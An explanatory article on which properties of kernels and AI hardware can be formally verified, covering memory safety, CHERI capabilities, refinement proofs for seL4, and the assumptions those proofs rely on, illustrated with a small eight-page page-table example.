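# Which properties of AI hardware and operating-system kernels can be formally verified

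## What a proof about a kernel or a chip states

Formal verification means proving, with an argument that a computer checks, that a mathematical model of a program or chip has a stated property in every case the model allows. The proof therefore covers inputs that nobody thought to test. Engineers apply formal verification mainly to small components that much else depends on. The usual example is the kernel of an operating system, the part that runs with full hardware privilege, because one error there can undo the protection of every program on the machine. Saidi, in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, describes the use of both proof and testing on a verified component that keeps the virtual machines of Amazon's cloud customers apart. Saidi treats the two methods as complements, since tests still cover the parts that nobody has verified.

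### The layers under an AI workload

The application, which is the program that trains or runs an AI model, sits at the top of the stack with its libraries. The driver is below it and operates one kind of device, in this case sending work to the accelerator. The kernel is below the driver and allocates memory and processor time. (GPU programmers also use "kernel" to mean a small program that runs on the accelerator.) In a data centre, the privileged software is often a hypervisor, which runs several virtual machines on one computer and keeps them isolated from each other.

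The instruction set architecture (ISA) specifies what each instruction does, but not its timing. A processor implements the ISA through its microarchitecture, which includes caches that hold recently used data, pipelines that overlap instructions, and predictors that estimate which instruction comes next. Designers describe the microarchitecture at register-transfer level (RTL), as registers and the logic between them, and software tools turn the RTL into a network of gates. The physical chip built from this design can overheat or have manufacturing defects.

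The accelerator, a GPU or similar chip, works alongside the host processor and does most of the arithmetic. It has its own microarchitecture and RTL, and it runs firmware, the vendor's software for the device itself. It reads and writes main memory directly (direct memory access, or DMA), so the page tables that confine ordinary programs do not restrict it. A separate piece of hardware, the IOMMU, limits which memory a device can reach.

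### A machine with eight pages

Suppose a computer has eight pages (fixed-size blocks) of memory, numbered 0 to 7, and runs two virtual machines, called guests. Guest A owns pages 0 to 3 and guest B owns pages 4 to 7. The kernel keeps a page table for each guest in kernel memory, outside these eight pages. Each table has four slots, numbered 0 to 3, and each slot is either empty or holds a page number. The processor lets a guest access only the pages listed in its table.

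To fill a slot, a guest makes the kernel call `map(guest, slot, page)`. The kernel supplies the first argument, so guest A cannot pose as guest B. The call `map(A, 2, 3)` writes the number 3 into slot 2 of A's table. If the slot exists and the guest owns the page, the kernel must write the entry and change nothing else. Otherwise, it must refuse the call and change nothing.

A tester might try both guests with every slot and every page, which makes 2 × 4 × 8 = 64 calls. If the kernel checked A's ownership with the condition `page < 4`, all 64 calls would behave correctly. But the page number arrives in a 32-bit register that can also hold negative numbers, and −1 is less than 4, so the kernel would accept `map(A, 0, −1)` and write −1 into the table. In binary, −1 is all ones. A processor with eight pages reads only the lowest three bits of the entry, 111, and would give A access to page 7,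 which belongs to B.

Testing every case is impractical. The slot and page together have 2⁶⁴ possible combinations of values for each guest, so testing them all for both guests from a single starting state would take nearly 1,200 years at a billion calls a second. The two tables have 390,625 legal starting states.

A proof treats the page number as an unknown, p, and must show from the code that p lies between 0 and 3 whenever the kernel accepts a call from A. The faulty check guarantees only that p < 4, so the proof fails, with p = −1 as a counterexample. With the condition `0 <= page && page < 4`, the proof succeeds for all 2³² values at once. Covering sequences of calls requires an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and stays true after every call. Here the invariant is that every filled slot in A's table holds a number from 0 to 3 and every filled slot in B's table holds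 a number from 4 to 7. It is true at the start because both tables are empty, and each call preserves it because the call either changes nothing or writes one page that the guest owns. Much of the work in verifying a real kernel consists of finding invariants and checking them against every operation.

### Model, specification and what remains trusted

Even this small proof is about descriptions of a machine. The model describes mathematically how the system behaves, including what the code does with its arguments and how the processor reads a table entry. The specification states precisely what the system should do, in this case the rule for `map`. Either can be wrong even when the proof is correct. If the model treats the entry −1 as naming no page, the faulty kernel can be proved to keep A out of B's memory. If the specification mistakenly said that A owns pages 0 to 4, a kernel proved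 to meet it would give A the first of B's pages. The result a proof checker certifies "is a conditional", in the words of *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics* (2026): the conclusion follows from the given definitions and assumptions. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) raises the same concern about a definition of multiplication that fails to capture multiplication.

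The trusted computing base (TCB) is everything unproved that must be correct for a guarantee to hold. *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (Hashimoto, Maeda and colleagues, 2026), a translation of a 2012 Japanese survey, traces the term to the US Defense Department's criteria for evaluating secure computers. Those criteria required the mechanism that enforces access rules to be resistant to tampering, impossible to bypass, and small enough to check completely.

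A recent kernel proof has all of these parts. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) proved a theorem about xv6, a small Unix-like kernel of 6,657 lines. Their model combines the formal description of the RISC-V instruction set adopted by RISC-V International with their own descriptions of shared memory, devices and power failures. The theorem covers the exact bytes of the compiled kernel and the initial contents of the disk, so the proof does not depend on the compiler being correct. The specification restricts what the system may print on the console. If the user types `echo hello world`, the system may respond only with `hello world` or one of a listed set of errors. The TCB consists of the proof checker and the model of the computer. The model may contain errors, since the work uncovered a bug in the RISC-V description itself. Kaashoek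 and Zeldovich claim only this theorem, and not that the kernel is "bug-free", because that term has no exact meaning to prove.

Other projects assume more without proof. *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions for seL4, a verified microkernel (a kernel reduced to a few mechanisms). They cover about 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors, about 1,200 lines of boot code, cache management, and the correct behaviour of any device that uses DMA. Every such proof also assumes that the physical chip works correctly. If a cosmic ray flips a bit in A's page table, the proof about `map` remains valid, but A may still reach page 7. The seL4 developers advise anyone who doubts the result to check these assumptions first, since they are much more likely to be wrong than the proof checker.

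### Safety, liveness and comparisons of two runs

A run of a system is the sequence of states it passes through. A safety property requires that something never happens, for instance that A's table never holds one of B's pages. If a run violates a safety property, one can identify the state where the violation occurs. A liveness property requires that something eventually happens, for instance that every call to `map` returns. No finite part of a run can show that this property is violated, because the call might still return later.

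Clarkson and Schneider (2009) explain in *Hyperproperties* that safety and liveness properties need different proofs. Proving a safety property requires an invariant, while proving liveness requires a well-foundedness argument, typically based on a quantity that shrinks with every step and cannot shrink forever, such as the number of slots left to search. Adding a deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property. For example, "`map` returns within 200 cycles" can be seen to fail at cycle 201 if `map` has not returned.

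A kernel that hangs at power-on satisfies the safety property about A's table, so it matters which kind of property a theorem states. The xv6 theorem is a safety property, and a kernel that prints nothing would satisfy it. As evidence that the theorem is not empty, Kaashoek and Zeldovich point to the kernel's behaviour in an emulator, where it does print its output.

Secrecy is harder to define because it cannot be judged from a single run. If A makes a call and receives the answer 1, only a comparison with a run in which B's data differ can show whether the answer depended on those data. Noninterference, the formal version of confidentiality, is defined by such a comparison. In one common form, it requires that whenever two runs start in states that look the same to A, everything A observes afterwards is also the same. Clarkson and Schneider call a property of a whole set of runs a hyperproperty.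 *Formalization of Security* (Barthe, 2026) attributes the usual proof to Goguen and Meseguer. The proof again works one step at a time, showing that if A cannot tell two states apart, A still cannot tell them apart after the system makes one step from each.

Such a property can be lost under refinement, the relation in which every behaviour of a detailed model is also a behaviour of a more abstract one. Clarkson and Schneider describe an abstract system that can output 0, 1 or a secret bit. Its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is, so by that standard it leaks nothing. A program that always outputs the secret bit refines this system, because the system allows that output, yet the program leaks everything. The two-run definition avoids this problem by rejecting the abstract system, which can show A different outputs from the same start. A proof that a kernel follows its specification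 therefore carries secrecy over to the code only if refinement preserves the definition of secrecy used.

### Four families of method

Interactive theorem proving puts the fewest limits on what one can state. The user writes definitions, a theorem and a proof in the language of a proof assistant such as Isabelle, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Lean. *A Case Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs in Verification* (2025) describes the process in Rocq. The assistant displays a goal, the user enters an instruction called a tactic, for example to argue by induction, and the assistant replaces the goal with smaller ones. A small core program checks each step against the rules of the logic. Users don't have to trust the automation around the core because, as *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* explains, the core rejects an invalid proof wherever it came from. People have to supply the specification, the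 invariants and the plan of the argument, and in practice the limit is the effort required. In a 2012 comparison of three approaches to verifying operating systems, Hashimoto and colleagues rated theorem proving best for the range of properties it can establish and worst for effort. AI agents have since taken over much of the writing, as they did for xv6.

A second approach keeps the proof next to the code and leaves the logical reasoning to an automated solver. In Verus, a tool for the Rust programming language, the programmer annotates a function with preconditions (what must hold when it starts) and postconditions (what must hold when it ends). Verus turns these into formulas and passes them to an SMT solver, a program that decides whether formulas about integers, arrays and the like can be true. For `map`, the postcondition would be the rule of the eight-page machine, which the faulty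 check would not satisfy. Loops require human thought because each needs an invariant that holds at the start of every pass. In a binary search, one such invariant is that everything to the left of the current range is smaller than the target. *Curriculum proof repair with learned counterexamples* (2026) identifies finding such invariants as a key obstacle to automation. A solver can also fail to prove a true statement. Developers then add intermediate assertions, use helper lemmas or rearrange the proof until the tool accepts it. *KVerus* (2026) describes this as much harder in a real kernel, where the lemmas are scattered over many files. The solver is usually part of the TCB too, and seL4's developers say that solvers such as Z3 provide less assurance than a proof assistant.

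Model checking asks for no proof at all. The tool takes a model and a property and searches for a run that violates it. Bounded model checking limits the search to k steps. With I for the initial states, T for a single step and P for the property, the tool asks a solver, in the notation of *Functional Reduction to Speed Up Bounded Model Checking* (2025), whether this formula can be true:

I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ ¬P(sₖ)

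A solution is a concrete run that breaks the property. For the faulty `map`, k = 1 is enough, and the solver could return −1 as the page number. If there is no solution for any k up to 3, no sequence of up to three calls breaks the property, whatever the arguments, but a fourth call might. If all of a program's loops end within the bound, finding no solution fully proves the property. Otherwise the verdict is "unknown", as *Software Verification with CPAchecker 3.0* (2024) explains.

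People still write a harness for these tools, a short piece of code that creates arbitrary inputs, restricts them by assumptions, calls the function and asserts a property of the result. *Small Harnesses, Default Checks, Limited Coverage* (Kolyakov, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,005 verification artifacts from 24 C and Rust projects. The median harness had seven lines. But 63% of the artifacts restricted the inputs and 31.2% replaced some functions with simplified stand-ins, and either choice can exclude the run that contains the bug. In 35 harnesses, the property contained an error.

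Unbounded model checking aims to prove that a property holds after any number of steps. One algorithm, k-induction, tries to show that if the property has held for k steps in a row, it holds at the next. This and related algorithms originated in hardware verification, and *Circuit-Based Program Verification* (2026) and earlier work later applied them to software. The attempt can be inconclusive when the property depends on values that build up over many steps, as *ESBMC-Arduino* (2026) reports for blocks with internal counters. Large systems are also harder to check because each additional bit of memory doubles the number of possible states.

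Equivalence checking compares two designs. The tool gives both the same unknown inputs, and a solver searches for a case in which their outputs differ. If there is none, the designs are equivalent. In *EquivFusion*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) checked the dot product, a central operation in AI arithmetic, for two vectors of two 8-bit integers each. They compared a few lines of PyTorch, the common library for neural networks, with a circuit of individual gates. The two were equivalent with 8-bit outputs, but with 32-bit outputs the solver found a mismatch caused by the way the circuit extended the sign of intermediate values. People must supply a trustworthy reference design and match the inputs and outputs of the two designs. If the reference is wrong, an equivalent circuit is wrong in the same way. Zhu and colleagues exclude designs that consist mostly of control logic with complicated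 behaviour over time, and recommend model checking for those.

### Five questions about one call

Whatever the method, someone has to choose the property, and for a call as small as `map` there are several to choose from. Saidi lists confidentiality and integrity, functional correctness, absence of runtime errors and memory safety as separate results for Amazon's component, and none of them is a bound on time. For the eight-page machine the questions are these:

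- Is the call in bounds? If the code fails to check the slot, `map(A, 4, 2)` writes just past the end of A's table, where the kernel may well keep the first entry of B's.
- Does it do what the specification requires? A version that refuses every request stays in bounds and never gives A one of B's pages, and it is useless.
- Does it keep A out of B's pages? Code can follow its specification exactly and fail here, if the specification allows a guest to map a page it does not own. A device with DMA can also reach page 5 without any call to `map`.
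- How long does it take? An answer in processor cycles needs a model of caches and pipelines, which the ISA leaves out.
- What does its duration reveal? Suppose `map` first searches every filled slot in both tables to see whether the page is already in use. A's calls then take longer when B has filled more slots, and A can learn how much memory B is using with nothing more than a clock, even if every call meets its deadline.

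## Memory safety and freedom from runtime errors

Memory safety is the property that a program touches only memory it has allocated and still holds. Spatial memory safety concerns where an access lands, so reading a fifth entry from a table of four violates it. Temporal memory safety concerns when the access happens. A program violates it by using a pointer after releasing the memory behind it, when the allocator may already have given that memory to another part of the system. Memory safety bugs account for around 70% of the vulnerabilities that Microsoft's security updates address, according to Bauereiss, Campbell and colleagues in *Verified Security for the Morello Capability-enhanced Prototype Arm Architecture*.

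Freedom from runtime errors is a wider property than memory safety. It also excludes integer overflow, division by zero, failed assertions and, in languages such as C, undefined behaviour, meaning operations to which the language standard gives no meaning. Division by zero does not corrupt memory, but in a kernel it can stop the whole machine.

A program can have both properties and still do the wrong thing. Suppose the kernel of the eight-page machine checks that the slot is between 0 and 3 and the page is between 0 and 7, but doesn't check who owns the page. The call `map(A, 0, 5)` then writes 5 into slot 0 of A's table. The write stays inside the table, nothing overflows, and page 5 exists, but guest A can now read a page that belongs to B.

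The same gap exists in production software. Dai, Liu and colleagues studied HyperEnclave, a hypervisor that Ant Group uses to protect sensitive programs from the operating system around them, in *Verifying Rust Implementation of Page Tables in a Software Enclave Hypervisor* (2024). Ant Group wrote HyperEnclave in Rust, a memory-safe language, but a wrongly filled page table could still have exposed protected memory. Dai and colleagues therefore had to prove separately that the page-table code was correct.

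### The obligation behind one array access

Suppose A's table holds four entries of four bytes each, and a kernel function reads an entry and its neighbour. The variable `slot` is an unsigned 32-bit number.

```
if slot + 1 < 4 {
    first  = table[slot];
    second = table[slot + 1];
}
```

For the first read, a verifier generates a proof obligation, a formula that must be true for the access to be safe:

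for every slot from 0 to 2³² − 1: if (slot + 1) mod 2³² < 4, then slot < 4

The condition comes from the `if`, and the conclusion comes from the length of the table. The "mod" is there because 32-bit addition wraps round to 0 after the largest number. A solver looks for a value that satisfies the condition but not the conclusion, and the only one is 4,294,967,295. Adding 1 to it gives 0, which passes the check, and on a 64-bit machine the program then reads about 17 gigabytes past the table. A test with a random slot has one chance in four billion of picking that value. If the programmer changes the condition to `slot < 3`, both reads are in bounds for every value and the solver finds no counterexample.

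A tool that checks for runtime errors also requires a proof that the addition does not overflow, slot + 1 < 2³². This condition fails for the same value of slot. Temporal safety requires that the table still be allocated at both reads. That is easy to show if nothing else can release the table, and much harder if another part of the kernel holds a pointer to it.

Memory safety is the most tractable of the properties people want from a kernel because nobody has to write a specification for each program. The rule that an index must be smaller than the length of the array, for example, is the same for every array in every program, so a tool can insert it automatically. By contrast, to prove `map` correct, someone must first write down who owns which page.

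People still have to write loop invariants and function preconditions. A kernel also needs a small specification of its own, because its allocator determines which memory counts as allocated.

### Four ways to establish it

Leaving memory-safety checks to the compiler takes the least effort. Hashimoto and colleagues compared verification methods and rated safe programming languages best for cost but worst for the range of properties they cover, while theorem proving was worst for cost and best for range. Rust gives each value a single owner, releases the memory when the owner goes out of scope, and rejects any program in which a reference could outlive the value it points to. These rules ensure temporal safety before the program runs.

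However, the compiler often cannot know the value of an array index, so it inserts a check that stops the program with a "panic" if the index is out of range. In Rust, the faulty read above would therefore crash instead of returning someone else's data, which is memory safe but still a runtime error.

Rust also lets programmers mark blocks of code as `unsafe`. Inside such a block they may use raw pointers, and the compiler does not check that these point to valid memory. Kernels need such blocks to reach device registers and page tables at addresses the compiler has no information about. A mistake in one block can corrupt data that safe code uses elsewhere, so the whole kernel's memory safety depends on every unsafe block being correct.

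Bounded model checking can examine those blocks. Kani, a model checker for Rust that originated at Amazon, takes a harness and looks for inputs that cause an overflow, a panic or an invalid pointer access. It unrolls each loop up to a fixed number of passes, called the bound. Four passes are enough for a loop over A's four slots, but for a loop over a list of arbitrary length, the result covers only lists up to the bound. Kani reports when a loop could have continued past the bound. It does not check for data races, in which two threads access the same memory without coordination.

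Solver-checked annotations remove the bound on loop passes. In Verus, a loop invariant covers any number of passes, and the solver must show that every index is in range before the program runs. *Beyond isolation* (Brun, Achermann and colleagues, 2023) reports that Verus also uses Rust's ownership rules to reason about which pointers may refer to the same memory, which reduces the proof effort. SPARK, a strict subset of Ada, works in a similar way. Its tools generate a proof obligation for each array index, arithmetic operation and division, and the programmer adds contracts where the solver needs help. If all the obligations are proved, the corresponding run-time checks can never fail. The proof does not cover calls to assembly or another language, where the tool assumes that the called code meets its contract.

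Memory safety can also follow from a proof of full functional correctness. Brun and colleagues compared five verified systems, among them the microkernel seL4, and credited all five with both memory safety and refinement of a specification. The model of C used for seL4 treats an invalid memory access as a failure. The specification allows no such failure, so the refinement proof has to show that none can occur. Proving memory safety this way takes a lot of work and makes sense only for those who want full correctness anyway.

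A correctness proof can also depend on memory safety. Dai and colleagues assumed Rust's memory safety in their correctness proof for HyperEnclave. Because safe Rust cannot turn an arbitrary integer into a pointer, they could use a simpler model of memory for its 2,130 lines. Their trusted computing base therefore included the Rust compiler and its safety guarantees, as well as some low-level functions that their model of Rust could not describe.

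### SPARK in NVIDIA's firmware

NVIDIA uses SPARK for some of the firmware in its chips. *Maximum Security Vision* (Sundaram), a post on NVIDIA's blog, says the company is working with AdaCore, which supplies the SPARK tools, to put Ada and SPARK into "certain firmware elements". *Exterminating Buffer Overflows and Other Embarrassing Vulnerabilities with SPARK Ada on Tegra* (Ochem, 2020) dates NVIDIA's interest in the language to 2018.

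The clearest account of what NVIDIA has proved comes from AdaCore, which supplies SPARK. AdaCore's *NVIDIA Adoption of SPARK Ushers in a New Era* reports the absence of runtime errors in NVIDIA's most critical components. It also reports that root-of-trust applications, the code on which a device's other security checks depend, conform to a specification. AdaCore also quotes NVIDIA's Marko Mitic as saying that SPARK can prove "whole classes of vulnerabilities will not ever happen". Security Point Break's *Resilience and Secure by Design Are Replacing Patch and Pray* (2025) names two components written in SPARK: the boot ROM, which nobody can change after manufacture, and a separation kernel that partitions the work on each RISC-V control core. According to AdaCore, a GPU contains tens of these cores.

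These are the companies' own accounts, but such results are routine for SPARK. They cover the control firmware, not the programs that do a GPU's arithmetic. For the separation kernel, freedom from runtime errors leaves the same gap as in `map`.

### Pointers that carry their bounds

CHERI, an extension to existing instruction sets, makes the processor check bounds. It replaces ordinary pointers, which are just numbers, with capabilities. A capability combines an address with a lower and an upper bound, a set of permissions (such as read, write and execute) and a one-bit tag that marks it as valid. If the kernel function above holds a capability for the 16 bytes of A's table, the read at slot 4,294,967,295 raises an exception.

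Programs cannot address the tag directly, and the hardware clears it whenever ordinary data overwrites a capability in memory. A program therefore cannot forge a capability from integers. It can derive a new one only from an existing one, and only by narrowing the bounds or dropping permissions. Ploix, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of Observational Correctness for the CHERIoT-Ibex Processor* that the address may move outside the bounds, because the processor checks it only when the program uses the capability.

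To save space, the hardware stores the bounds in a compressed form that resembles floating-point numbers. On Morello, Arm's prototype of a CHERI processor, the address and all the other information fit into 128 bits plus the tag. As a result of the compression, some combinations of address and bounds have no encoding. The processor has to detect these cases and clear the tag, which makes the circuit more complicated.

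With CHERI, the programming error still occurs, but it causes an exception instead of silent corruption. Bauereiss and colleagues cite an estimate that CHERI's memory safety would have stopped 30% to 70% of vulnerabilities reported to Microsoft in 2019, depending on how software used it. Adapting the kernel of FreeBSD, a Unix-like operating system, to CHERI required changing 0.18% of its lines. Developers can also check for these exceptions before running the program. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a bounded model checker for C and other languages, describes a version that encodes the processor's capability check on every pointer operation as a constraint for the solver.

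### Proofs about the instruction set

A single instruction that widens a capability would defeat the whole scheme. Bauereiss and colleagues therefore proved that, for Morello's complete instruction set, the set of capabilities that code can reach never grows during normal execution, whatever code runs. They call this property reachable capability monotonicity. Arm's 62,000-line specification became 210,000 lines in the proof assistant Isabelle.

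Bauereiss and colleagues identified four properties of a single instruction and showed that no sequence of instructions with these properties can increase the available authority. They then proved that Morello's instructions have the four properties, mostly using automatic tactics. The main proof took two people about 24 person-months, after 23 person-months of preparation. It exposed several bugs before Arm had finalised the design. An earlier proof of a similar theorem, for a CHERI version of the MIPS instruction set, covered only about 6,000 lines of specification.

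The Morello theorem assumes that the mapping from virtual to physical addresses stays fixed, so the kernel code that manages page tables still has to be trusted or verified. It also assumes that no external debugger is active and that the privileged instructions for creating capabilities are disabled, and it covers only sequential execution. *Morello-Cerise* (2025) goes further for the same instruction set and proves that software components can be securely encapsulated even when unknown code runs alongside them.

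### Proofs about the circuits

A correct instruction set does not help if the chip implements it wrongly. Bauereiss and colleagues did not attempt to verify Morello's hardware, a task they considered extremely challenging. Existing RTL proofs cover much smaller processors.

Gao and Melham, in *End-to-End Formal Verification of a RISC-V Processor Extended with Capability Pointers*, verified the CHERI instructions of CHERI-Flute, a 64-bit processor with a five-stage pipeline. Because they translated the specification by hand and an instruction can fail in more than a dozen ways, they covered only successful executions and left out cases where the processor must refuse an access.

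Ploix and colleagues avoided this limitation by building a tool that translates the official specification automatically. Their target was CHERIoT-Ibex, a 32-bit processor for embedded devices with three pipeline stages and no cache, branch predictor or virtual memory. They proved that, from the same initial state, the processor and the specification produce the same sequence of memory accesses forever. The proof excludes debug mode, memory bus errors, and the results of multiplication and division.

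The work revealed around 30 bugs, four of which allowed a capability to gain authority. One was an overflow much like the one in the array example. The processor compared the address with the upper bound minus the width of the access. With an upper bound of 0 and a width of 4, the subtraction wrapped round to 2³² − 4, so the processor allowed accesses outside the capability's range.

Duque Antón, Jauch and colleagues (2024), in *VeriCHERI*, checked the same processor without any specification of its instructions. Their method takes an arbitrary memory address and assumes that no capability in the processor grants access to it. The tool must then prove that the processor does not access that address and that, one clock cycle later, still no capability grants access to it. By induction, the address stays protected while the same task runs. The solver treats the address as an unknown, so the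 result holds for every address.

To state the assumption, Duque Antón and colleagues had to find all 40 places in the circuit that can hold a capability, including a buffer in the pipeline. The study took about two person-months, and no single check ran for longer than 31 minutes. They found that storing a capability takes two memory writes and that the processor checked the bounds only for the first, so the second could fall outside them. They also found that the setup guide gave the wrong polarity for the pin that enables CHERI, so an engineer who followed it would have switched the protection off. Checking a further property, which compares two runs, revealed a timing leak that no comparison with an instruction set could have shown.

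*COSMIC verification* (Ploix and van der Maas, March 2026) describes ongoing work on a larger processor, CVA6-CHERI, a version of a 64-bit core that can run Linux. At that point, the partial proof covered the register results of instructions that manipulate capabilities, of basic arithmetic and of jumps without exceptions. It did not yet cover memory accesses, exceptions, the program counter or the control registers. It had already exposed five bugs, including an instruction that could produce wrong bounds.

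Software on a correct CHERI processor can still leak a capability. *Formal Verification of Capability-Safety in the CHERIoT-Ibex Processor* (Rosemeyer, 2025) examines the part of an embedded operating system that "unseals" capabilities, making locked ones usable again for code with the right authority. It checks the compiled machine code running on the CHERIoT-Ibex RTL, so the proof doesn't depend on a compiler or a separate model of the instruction set being correct. The check found a previously unknown bug. When an exception occurred, the code left the pointer to the unsealed object where the caller could access it.

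## Functional correctness of kernels

An implementation is functionally correct if it does only what its specification allows. A kernel's specification has to cover every call a program can make, including malformed ones. The usual way to prove that the code meets its specification is refinement, which requires every behaviour of the code to also be a behaviour of the specification. A behaviour can be an endless sequence of calls, so a proof can't compare behaviours one by one. Forward simulation reduces the comparison to single steps.

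The method needs a relation R, which holds between an abstract state σ and a concrete state c when σ correctly describes c. R must hold between the two initial states, and every step of the code must preserve it:

for all σ, c and c′: if R(σ, c) holds and the code can go from c to c′, then the specification allows a step from σ to some σ′ such that R(σ′, c′) holds

The two steps must also return the same result to the caller. By induction, every sequence of calls to the code then has a matching sequence in the specification that returns the same results.

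### Forward simulation for `map`

For the eight-page machine, the abstract state can be a set of triples (guest, slot, page), one for each filled slot. The specification of `map` is then:

```
if slot is 0, 1, 2 or 3 and guest owns page:
    remove any triple (guest, slot, ...) from the set
    add (guest, slot, page)
    answer "ok"
otherwise:
    answer "refused"
```

The concrete state is an array T of eight elements, with A's slots at positions 0 to 3 and B's at positions 4 to 7. If A is guest 0 and B is guest 1, slot s of guest g is at position 4g + s. Each element holds a page number or an "empty" marker.

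```
if (0 <= slot && slot < 4 && owns(guest, page)) {
    T[4*guest + slot] = page;
    return OK;
}
return REFUSED;
```

R holds when, for every guest g, every slot s from 0 to 3 and every number p, the set contains (g, s, p) exactly if T[4g + s] contains p. At the start, the set and every element of the array are empty.

Suppose A's slot 2 holds page 1 and B's slot 0 holds page 6. The set is {(A, 2, 1), (B, 0, 6)}, and the array has 1 at position 2 and 6 at position 4. The call `map(A, 2, 3)` writes 3 at position 2, and the specification replaces (A, 2, 1) with (A, 2, 3). The new set describes the new array, so R still holds.

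The general argument has two cases. If the code rejects a call, so does the specification, and neither state changes. If the code accepts a call, it changes only position 4g + s, and the specification leaves exactly one triple for that guest and slot, containing the page now stored at that position. Every other slot keeps its contents in both states, because each combination of guest and slot has a different position.

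That last step depends on the slot being at most 3. If the programmer leaves out the check, `map(A, 4, 2)` writes to position 4 and replaces B's page 6 with page 2. The specification rejects the call and keeps (B, 0, 6), so R no longer holds and the proof fails.

Once the proof is complete, we can learn about the array by reasoning about the set. For example, the specification adds a triple for A only if A owns the page. All of A's triples therefore have pages from 0 to 3, and by R the same is true of A's part of the array.

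### seL4, from specification to C

According to *seL4* (Heiser, 2026), seL4 was the first kernel with a proof that its implementation meets a specification of its functions. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2010) carried out the proof in Isabelle and describe it in *seL4: Formal Verification of an Operating-System Kernel*. The kernel then had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly, and the proof covered about 7,500 lines of the C.

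The proof connects three descriptions of the kernel. The abstract specification describes what each call does, using sets, lists and trees. The executable specification describes how the kernel does it, using concrete data structures and algorithms. The C code adds the exact memory layout. Klein and colleagues proved that the executable specification refines the abstract one and that the C code refines the executable one. Since refinement is transitive, the C code refines the abstract specification.

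The scheduler, which decides which thread runs next, illustrates the difference between the levels. In the abstract specification, it may pick any thread that is ready to run, or the idle thread, which does nothing. The executable specification narrows this choice with a fixed rule that threads take turns within each priority level. It also keeps a queue for each priority so that the scheduler can find the next thread quickly. These queues duplicate information in the threads' own records, so the proof has to show that the two always agree. Forward simulation allows this narrowing because it requires only that each concrete step match some permitted abstract step.

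The executable specification came from a prototype that the kernel's designers wrote in Haskell, a functional programming language. They then rewrote the prototype by hand in C for speed. Neither translation has to be trusted, because the proof is about the C code itself.

Most of the work went into invariants. Klein and colleagues proved about 80 of them on the executable specification, and these carry over to the C data structures. Simple examples are that no two kernel objects overlap in memory and that back pointers in a list point to the right elements. The hardest ones concern capabilities, which in seL4 are records kept by the kernel that identify an object and grant rights to it. (CHERI's capabilities are pointers that the processor checks.) Before the kernel reuses a block of memory, it must make sure that nothing still refers to it. One group of invariants guarantees that every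 live object has a capability in the right place in a central data structure, with enough information to find everything that refers to the object. The kernel can then do a quick comparison of neighbouring pointers instead of searching the whole system.

The model represents programs outside the kernel as steps that can make arbitrary changes to any memory those programs can access. The theorem therefore covers malicious programs as well as faulty ones.

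The first refinement step of the proof led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the executable one. Roughly half of these fixed errors in algorithms or design, such as missing checks on user input. The step to C exposed 160 more bugs, only 16 of which had also been found in testing, early use or static analysis. Most were typos or misreadings of the specification, but many could have crashed the kernel or created a security vulnerability.

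Klein and colleagues designed the kernel to make this proof possible. It runs with interrupts disabled, so an interrupt cannot stop a call at an arbitrary point. During operations that can take a long time, such as deleting an object, the kernel checks for waiting interrupts at a few chosen points. If it finds one, it leaves the operation, handles the interrupt and then restarts the operation. The C code contains no `goto` statements or calls through function pointers, and it never takes the address of a local variable.

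### From C to machine code

A proof about C code does not cover the program that runs if the compiler translates the code wrongly. The compiler's developers and the people who wrote the proof may also interpret an ambiguous part of the C standard differently. The seL4 Foundation's release notes, *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026), mention a fix for a case in which GCC 14.2, the compiler used for seL4, miscompiled the call that a program uses to give up the processor.

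GCC has hundreds of thousands of lines of code by Heiser's estimate, so proving it correct would be a huge task. The seL4 team instead uses translation validation, which checks the compiler's output for one particular program. After GCC compiles the kernel, automatic tools prove that the machine code has the same meaning as the C code in the correctness proof. The check fails if a compiler error changes that meaning. The tools include the SMT solvers Z3 and SONOLAR, so this step gives somewhat less assurance than the proofs in Isabelle. It also works only with certain compiler settings.

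Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* reports this binary proof for two architectures, 32-bit Arm (ARMv7) and 64-bit RISC-V. The RISC-V proof dates from 2021 (microkerneldude, *seL4 on RISC-V verified to binary code*, 2021), and RISC-V International describes it as the first for any 64-bit architecture.

The proofs apply to specific configurations of the kernel. The table combines the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* with later results announced by Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by the leaders of seL4's verification.

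| Configuration | C code meets specification | Machine code matches C | Integrity and confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | yes | yes | yes |
| 32-bit Arm, hypervisor mode | yes | no | no |
| 64-bit Arm, hypervisor mode | yes | no | yes, since August 2026 |
| 64-bit RISC-V | yes | yes | yes |
| 64-bit RISC-V with real-time extensions | yes, since June 2026 | no | no |
| 64-bit x86 | yes | no | no |

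What has been proved also depends on the details of a configuration. The first row is for a kernel without floating-point support on one board. A 32-bit Arm configuration with floating point on another board has only the functional correctness proof. The 64-bit Arm row is for NVIDIA's Tegra X2 chip. The x86 proof does not cover hypervisor mode or the fast path, an optimised route through the kernel for frequent calls.

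### The limits of the seL4 proofs

All of these proofs assume that the kernel runs on a single processor core. *seL4 Multikernel Roadmap and Concurrency Verification* (Lewis, 2024) attaches this condition to the claim that seL4 is the most highly assured kernel in the world. Forward simulation treats a kernel call as one step, but an invariant can be false partway through the call, for instance when the kernel has changed only one of the two pointers that link two list elements. With one core and no interrupts, no other code runs at that moment, but a second core running the same kernel could follow the wrong pointer.

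Proofcraft is working on a multikernel, in which each core runs its own instance of seL4 but applications can still use several cores. It reported progress in April 2026, and the seL4 Foundation's *Development Roadmap* schedules the project to finish in the third quarter of 2028.

Verification of the mixed-criticality version of seL4 (MCS) is partly complete. MCS gives each task a budget of processor time, so that a critical control task can share a core with less important ones. In March 2026, Heiser expected its verification to finish in 2027. Proofcraft announced the functional correctness proof for 64-bit RISC-V on 29 June 2026 and is now adapting it to 64-bit Arm. Work on these proofs uncovered some of the problems fixed in the July release.

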